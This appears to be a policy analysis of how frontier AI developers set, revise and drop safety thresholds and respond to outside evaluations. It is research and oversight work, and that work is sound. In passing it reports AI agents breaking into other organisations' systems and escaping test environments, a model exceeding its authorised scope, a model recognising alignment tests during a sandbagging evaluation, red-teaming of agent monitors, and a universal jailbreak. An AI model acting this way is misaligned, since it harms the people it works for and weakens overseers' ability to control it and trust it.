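The samples behind these answers are too small and too selective to show how common it is for AI developers to ignore outside safety metrics and trust their own. Even if the four industry participants in Li and colleagues' study had been chosen at random, and all four preferred internal tests, the result would be weak evidence of a general rule. If only 47% of industry practitioners preferred internal tests, all four members of a random group would still prefer them about 5% of the time.

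People may also describe their work as more careful than it is. An employee has a reason to say that internal tests inform important decisions, because denying it would mean admitting that the company decides without good evidence. Researchers who build benchmarks may prefer to blame a lack of feedback rather than a lack of quality. Interviewing several people about the same release and comparing their accounts with dated test results would help correct for this.

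The interviews also provide little evidence about how developers measure the most dangerous capabilities. The participants in Li and colleagues' study worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, where a company with millions of users can learn a lot from their conversations. A company can't rely on user feedback to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. For those risks, frontier developers have used private tests that outside experts helped design, so a company that ignores published benchmarks may still depend on outsiders.

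Most of the measures that practitioners ignored were academic ones that nobody required them to use. They ignored them for reasons such as poor fit and little time. Those reasons would probably make a compulsory metric unpopular too, but a company can't drop one just because its engineers dislike it. Staff at Chinese chatbot companies could describe how engineers treat a test with a pass mark set by a government body, but only nine of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review included participants from Asia.

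## Case histories: indicators that developers designed, borrowed, revised or dropped

The history of one indicator can reveal more than interviews, which depend on people's memories, or a scorecard, which records a company's promises at a single date. It may include the moment when a model gets close to a threshold and the company has to act on it, change it or drop it. Anthropic's thresholds are a good place to start because the company publishes a log of its revisions.

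### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It promised to introduce stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if a model became capable enough, for example at biology that could help someone make a dangerous weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

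In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third set, ASL-3, which includes filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, says earlier versions led it to develop these filters. If so, the threshold reached the fourth level of adoption, where an indicator changes a decision. But this is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway for fear of lawsuits.

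Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising the policy. The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes these changes.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
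| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stopped requiring stronger safeguards when a model can copy itself and survive on its own, and required more testing instead | This ability, at the level first considered, does not need ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
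| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the larger danger |

Each of these changes gave Anthropic more discretion or less to do. The last took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards, so the company relaxed a requirement just as it had to meet it. But version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and version 2.1 added one for models that could help a state's weapons programme.

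### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development and release if a model reached a threshold and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The most important change in version 3.0 was the removal of this implied commitment.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From version 2.0 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

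Anthropic's revised policy kept the safeguards already in place, but protection against model theft by a foreign state, which the old policy required at higher capability levels, became a recommendation to the whole industry. The revision also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Later that year, the company had to answer questions from the European Commission about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. A company that controls its own list of dangers can remove one shortly before it becomes urgent, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

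In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public Roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an automated system at least as good as the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around the company's filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the two on its biological weapons filters and declared the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The clear comparison and deadline make this goal easier to check than most capability thresholds, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

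### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, they passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that better models are available by the time they finish.

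Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and that no single firm could implement some of the safeguards in its higher levels. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 defence of frequently revised safety policies appears above, led the development of version 3.0. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he notes that Anthropic could always revise its commitments but accepts that readers could easily think they were binding. Critics consider that impression the main issue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks the company for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them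 and now have less reason to trust new ones. In a second post, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little risk. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have made by itself, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

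The best argument for the change is about incentives. If crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, a company has a reason to find that its model is just below the threshold. In the inequality for adoption, these consequences are part of the loss *L* from publishing a bad result. Removing them makes it easier for the company to report the result honestly, but the result then has less effect on what the company does. Anthropic could have addressed the same problem by keeping the consequences and letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

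### A threshold replaced as models approached it

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The second threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

By late 2025, models were getting close to the first threshold. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that when Anthropic released that model, it expected to treat future models as needing the next safety level for autonomy. The next model, Opus 4.6, saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

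Sixteen people are too few to settle a close question. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all given the same answer, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed. The employees also had an interest in the outcome, since a "yes" would have meant more work and perhaps a delay.

Version 3.0, released the same month, removed the entry-level threshold and kept only the higher one. It also removed the duty to publish a case, though Anthropic recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining threshold. A threshold that depends on 16 opinions is a poor one, so Anthropic had a good reason to replace it. But its models were further from reaching the remaining threshold, and reaching the old one no longer has any consequence.

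### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic now considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates to twice its normal pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

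Doubling the pace means achieving two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A company moving at twice that pace would achieve two such years' gain, 9 × 9 = 81, in one year. At *r* times the normal pace, the yearly gain is 9 to the power *r*, so 1.5 times the normal pace gives a 27-fold gain and 1.9 times gives about a 65-fold gain.

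Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI restored it to normal, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of a process in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and admits that this has been hard to define.

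### How Anthropic judged its own acceleration

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The 1.5 figure is below the twofold mark, but because it is a minimum, it does not rule out a twofold acceleration.

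On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside indicator that combines many benchmarks into one number. The adapted index bears directly on Anthropic's own threshold. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

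The interval includes 2, so the data don't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also relied on unreleased models, which a system card for a released model would not describe.

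Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is compatible with a pace of 1.9. If people's work took up half the time of a research project and running experiments the other half, making the people 12 times faster would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.85. Employees may also overestimate how much the model helps. A company that used productivity surveys in place of a direct measure of progress could therefore greatly exaggerate its acceleration.

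Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic judged in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a document for investors before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The two answers don't contradict each other, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future. But a company can be sued for leaving out a known risk when it sells shares, and this may have encouraged a franker answer in the second document.

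### What followed from crossing the threshold

Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold mostly leads to security work, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic must delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over all its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy can propose changes to it. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up, and regulators have no vote.

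On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 20 days after the announcement to investors, but that doesn't establish that the threshold caused it. In September, before Anthropic considered the threshold met, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The policy also lets the company pause for other reasons.

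The threshold reached the third level of adoption because Anthropic had written down what it would do. Outside pressure also affected how the company used the threshold. Anthropic had invited METR in, and METR's analysis came out five days before the announcement to investors. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about its internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a guide to going faster.

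### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

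In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can do all the engineering for a regulated or new threat without a person. The earlier deadline for Critical models makes sense because someone could steal such a model before its release, or it could cause harm while staff test it.

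GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in the post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

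These steps match the framework. The controls began during development, and OpenAI then restricted what most customers could do with the model. The rating therefore appears to have reached the fourth level of adoption. OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes also made a Critical rating more likely. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, so OpenAI had strong reasons to restrict a model with advanced hacking skills whatever its rating. A Critical rating also allows release if OpenAI itself concludes that its safeguards are good enough.

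OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. For instance, an agent asked to repair one database would fail such a test if it also changed the passwords on another.

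The version of the framework that METR compared tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not whether a model stays within an authorised scope. The test therefore seems to have changed a major decision without any published threshold, skipping the third level of adoption. This supports the idea that developers act on tests they design around their own decisions. If OpenAI releases a later version, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the model improved or the company accepted a lower score, because they have no published threshold to check it against.

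### Google DeepMind's levels and the choice of baseline

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To define one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need. The levels cover misuse, machine learning research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. The misuse levels resemble OpenAI's. However, DeepMind defines its first weapons level by the expected additional harm, while OpenAI describes who could do what with the model's help.

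All three companies measure at least some of the help a model gives against a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a threshold from rising as public models improve. Magic set its threshold just above the best public model's score, so the threshold could rise as those models improved.

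However, a model can cross a threshold with a fixed baseline even when withholding it would prevent little harm. Suppose free models already give a novice 90% of the help available from a new one. The new model would still cross a threshold based on 2021, but its developer can argue that it adds only a small risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This requirement makes the argument harder to use, but crossing the threshold no longer determines by itself whether the company goes ahead.

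### SWE-bench Verified

Developers adopt some outside measures voluntarily. SWE-bench is an academic benchmark that gives a model a bug from a real software project and runs automated tests on its fix. It measures capability, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the tests that indicate how far AI could take over AI research. OpenAI adapted the benchmark in 2024, publishing a selection of 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified.

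The adapted version became a standard way to advertise a coding model. OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported a new high of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Developers had good reasons to use the benchmark. It was free and automatic, and customers could compare the scores.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, its own version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains why on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Models had also seen some of the problems during training.

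The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct repair except a particular expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the expected answers would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only three points lower. A much higher score might have meant that a model had memorised the expected answers, so the benchmark was least informative about the best models.

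SWE-bench Verified reached the second level of adoption across the industry because companies published their scores. The benchmark is public, so others could keep using it even if OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By mid-2026, R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* used a different test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the three models scored 77.8%, 69.2% and 58.6%, far enough apart for a buyer to compare them again.

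This is a clear case of a developer dropping a measure after finding it flawed. The measure was also easy to drop because scores had stopped rising much, every company lost the same way to advertise its models, and no safeguard depended on the result.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Unlike a percentage score, it has no fixed ceiling. A horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however quickly the model works. METR can also calculate the horizon for a higher success rate, which matters more to someone who has to rely on the result. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, the best model had a horizon of one hour and ten minutes at an 80% success rate.

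METR has measured many of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic uses the trend in its publications. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months and suggested that, if the trend held, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. At that rate, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in a little over nine months.

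But METR had warned in May that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Long tasks are expensive to create, since METR needs to know how long people take to finish them. If a test contained only five tasks of a certain length and a model completed three, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The measure has no fixed maximum, but METR can't use it reliably at lengths for which it lacks enough suitable tasks.

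Anthropic's use of the measure reaches the second level of adoption. None of the thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy refers to a time horizon. METR owns the measure and can revise it without asking Anthropic, which makes it more credible as a description of progress but less attractive as a trigger for an expensive safeguard. If a company tied its releases to a time horizon, they would also depend on METR's ability to write longer tasks.

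### Measures of research automation that few companies use

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how much of a company's research AI does and whether people can still supervise it, which a time horizon doesn't measure. Companies already publish results for some of them, such as benchmarks of AI research skills and tests of whether models deceive their users. Others would require data that only the company has.

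| Proposed metric | How a company would measure it | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | Tell an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting, and count how often monitors catch it | A realistic copy of its own research systems |
| Subversion incidents | Count real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | A definition of an incident and a way to detect one |
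| Defects after review | Find the share of AI-generated code and analysis with faults, by how closely people checked it | A system to label and track the work |
| Capital share | Divide spending on computing by total research spending | A calculation from its accounts |
| Permission lists | List what AI systems may do without human approval | Regular updates from every team |

An oversight test gives a percentage that could support a threshold. If monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 goes undetected is 64%. A company could use such a figure to decide how much unsupervised work to give its AI systems. The estimate would still depend on whether a model told to sabotage research behaves like one that does so by itself.

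Capital share, the easiest metric to collect, is harder to interpret. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. If it replaces half of its staff with AI at no extra computing cost, the share rises to 86%. The share would also rise to 86% if the company kept all its staff and the price of computing doubled. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics in combination. For instance, an increase in AI's involvement in high-stakes decisions would be worrying if defects in its work also increased.

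Developers have little reason to publish the most revealing of these metrics. A company might advertise that it detects a high share of sabotage, but if it had many incidents it would worry about customers and regulators. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the industry. The European Commission took a step in this direction when it requested the number of escaped agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but incident counts mean little until all companies use the same definition of an incident.

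### Learning or evasion

Developers can reply to critics that a careful organisation should revise poor metrics. A company that never changed its indicators would probably have stopped paying attention to them. OpenAI would have misled people by continuing to promote SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic would have learned little from running saturated autonomy tests on every new model.

The reply is convincing when a revision makes an indicator more accurate without changing its consequences. OpenAI's audit did this, since the benchmark had no consequences attached. Anthropic's July 2026 change is another good example, even though it narrowed the definition of acceleration while progress was speeding up. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, so if the change was meant to avoid that, it did not help for long.

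Version 3.0 is harder to defend in this way. Ambiguous tests were a reason to find better tests or to let someone outside the company decide, but they don't explain why Anthropic also removed its promise to pause. Anthropic justified that change by pointing to its competitors' behaviour, which may be a good reason but is unrelated to learning how to measure. Both kinds of change came in one document, so a reader who accepts the changes to measurement can easily accept the removal of the promise too.

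The November announcement fits both interpretations. Anthropic may have been more candid because the truth no longer required it to stop, or the announcement may have been easy to make because the threshold no longer mattered much. The pause later that month makes the second view less convincing, but the pause was voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when to end it.

A company could make its motives easier to judge by reporting the old indicator alongside the new one for a year. If Anthropic had kept reporting whether each model could do an entry-level researcher's job, readers would know when its models crossed the threshold it removed in February 2026, and what the company would then have had to publish. This would have taken little extra work, because staff had already been answering that question.

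## Follow-up studies: whether outside findings change what developers do

When OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the company could shelve the release, whereas an outside evaluator who found the same problem could only report it. Researchers can study what happens after such reports by collecting published findings and looking for the developer's response to each.

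### The Belfer Center's count

Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined whether outside findings change what developers do in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

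| Group of findings | Number | What put a finding in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | It concerned a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | It reported test evidence of a problem in an identifiable model or developer, and developers' public safety frameworks suggest that the problem could be a credible hazard |
| Significant risks | 179 | It met risk criteria that the researchers had set in advance |
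| No documented response | 154 | The company had not published a specific, proportionate response that credited the finding |

The first filter removed 81% of the findings. It would exclude, for instance, a report that chatbots in general tend to flatter users, because no company could be expected to respond to it. Using the developers' frameworks to define a hazard makes the result harder for companies to dismiss, since the industry itself named the dangers. But the count may also miss harms that the frameworks seldom cover, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

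To count as a response, a mitigation had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. For example, if an institute showed that a certain style of prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, a company that wrote "we retrained our biology filter after the institute reported this attack" would meet the definition. Thanking the institute and promising to keep improving would not, nor would retraining the filter without mentioning the institute.

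Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%) had a response that met the definition. Casper and colleagues also looked for responses from policymakers and documented them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

### Silence and inaction

The count groups companies that quietly fixed a flaw with companies that did nothing. If *f* is the share of findings that developers fixed and *c* is the share of those fixes that they announced with credit, the researchers observed only *f* × *c*, which was 14%. That result is consistent with any fix rate from 14%, if developers credited every fix, to 100%, if they credited about one in seven. If they credited a quarter of their fixes, for example, they fixed 56% of the findings.

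Developers may keep quiet about a fix because they don't want to help attackers, or because crediting an outsider would mean admitting that their own staff missed something. Evaluators who test a model before its release often work under confidentiality agreements, so if the developer fixes a flaw then, the public may never learn that it existed. Published findings would then overrepresent the problems that developers left alone. Developers also can't fix some problems. For example, a company that has published a model's weights cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

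Other errors would make developers look more responsive than they are. A company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Disagreements over coding matter less than any of these errors, because moving ten findings out of the "no response" group would only lower the figure from 86% to 80%.

Casper and colleagues rightly conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. That is a serious problem even if many private fixes exist, because legislators cannot find out whether voluntary testing works.

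Companies hold records that would settle the question by showing when each finding arrived, who decided what to do, what changed and whether anyone tested the change. An auditor could inspect the records for a random 50 of the 154 findings in confidence and publish only the number that led to a fix. If that number were 35, companies making fixes without disclosing them would explain most of the 86%, whereas if it were only five, most of the 86% would be explained by companies not acting.

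Evaluators could also learn something without the records by repeating their tests on later versions. Models change for many reasons, though, so a flaw may disappear without anyone having read the report. To account for this, evaluators could report flaws in two batches. Suppose an evaluator finds 60 minor flaws, reports 30 chosen at random, and retests all 60 a month later before reporting the rest. If 18 of the reported flaws and six of the unreported ones are gone, reporting probably accounts for about 12 of the 18 fixes. This design would suit only less serious flaws, because nobody should delay reporting a dangerous one for an experiment.

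### Cases in which developers made a fix

Developers have publicly reported some changes they made in response to outside findings. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken over the session, with about a 50% success rate. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic announced that it had restructured some of its safeguards in response to attacks devised by the American and British institutes.

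These cases suggest that developers respond readily when a finding resembles an ordinary software bug. The evaluator can demonstrate the attack, an engineer can reproduce it, and the company can fix it and still sell the product. A finding that a model is good at planning cyberattacks lacks these advantages, since the capability may be part of what customers pay for.

In a later case, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outsiders could not have found these by testing a model through its public interface. To show that the finding reached the fourth level of adoption, Anthropic would have to document what it changed, and METR would have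 to try the attacks again.

An outside finding can also influence how a developer thinks safeguards should be tested. Britain's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguard tests should match the strongest attacker a developer claims to withstand.

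### Time and access before a release

A finding is most useful to a developer while it can still change the model or postpone the launch. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, which include attacks by experts and sometimes trials with human users, can take several more weeks.

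Few developers allow enough time for all of that. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the terms companies had given outside testers by November 2025, based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over two weeks, at most three | Version without safety training or filters | OpenAI approves reports on tests before release; evaluators can freely publish independent tests of the released model |
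| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over three weeks, at most five | Model with filters switched off | DeepMind's staff rate the severity of results and write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Over five weeks | Version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early versions of the model | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
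| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, without approval once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's, DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. xAI and Google DeepMind did not name their evaluators, so nobody can ask those evaluators whether the stated terms match their experience.

In three weeks, the British institute could complete its first two tiers, but little time would remain for the developer to fix a problem and for anyone to retest it. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. Their results could still influence the public release, but they came too late to prevent harm from internal use. Agents escaped from test environments during internal use in 2026.

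How much access testers have determines what they can find, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The LessWrong post *UK AISI* calls the British institute's list of needs the most important part of its lessons. The list includes a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the ability to train the model further.

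Records of a model's reasoning can matter just as much. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator without the records would have reported only the correct answers, which looked reassuring on their own. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to such records since GPT-5.

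### Confidentiality, payment and the right to publish

Developers worry that external evaluation will leak their technology, and evaluators worry that developers will record their questions and train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testing is useful only if both sides' information stays confidential. xAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai claim not to keep evaluators' inputs or the model's answers, although Google DeepMind's evaluators sometimes agree to share them. To address developers' concerns, RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) drew on 39 experts to match each type of access with its security risks, so that a company need not refuse all deep access because some of it is dangerous.

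Confidentiality can also limit what the public reads. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of evaluators' reports on GPT-5 appeared in its system card, though METR published its full report separately. If a developer leaves an evaluator's most worrying result out of the card, the evaluator has less influence on customers and regulators, and the developer faces less pressure to act on that result.

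Outside evaluators can also depend on developers for money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluators and funders behind 519 evaluations in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared repeatedly in different companies' cards. Developers funded some of the organisations that helped to evaluate them, and Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time. Expert work has to be funded, and payment doesn't make a result wrong, but an evaluator with only two or three possible clients cannot easily afford to lose one.

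A commenter on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* compares AI evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In the commenter's account, the auditors stayed quiet about fraud because Enron was too valuable a client. AI evaluators face a similar choice even when they take no money, since they may lose access to the next model if they speak out.

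Evaluators can avoid that dependence by testing models that anyone can obtain. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* notes whether the company took part in each evaluation, and METR's June 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement. However, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to unpaid and uninvited testers, and that companies' policies often discouraged such work. Stanford HAI recommends a legal safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith.

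### When a developer can reasonably reject a finding

Developers also ignore some findings because they think the tests were poor. In its playbook, OpenAI warns that a score can mislead when a model finds a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task, when it has seen the answers in training, or when the task is impossible to complete. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed successes that came from shortcuts. If METR had published the first figure, OpenAI could have rejected it with good reason.

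Tests can also understate a danger. When the AI Security Institute raised a model's token budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, the model's performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Such a result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it that way.

This advice should make careful findings harder to dismiss, because an evaluator who states which claim the test supports, how much effort went into it and how reviewers checked for shortcuts has already answered most technical objections. But the advice comes from a company that the evaluators test, and a developer could use the same list to find a flaw in almost any unwelcome result. A developer that rejects a finding on these grounds could reasonably be asked to name the flaw and publish the results of a corrected test.

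The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the industry's view of what outside assessors are for. They can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum considers replication especially useful when a developer reports that a model falls just below a dangerous threshold. Developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, whose work complements internal testing without replacing it. An assessor hired to confirm the developer's tests or fill gaps in them will mostly work with indicators that the developer designed. Only an assessor who uses different methods is likely to introduce a measure that the developer did not choose.

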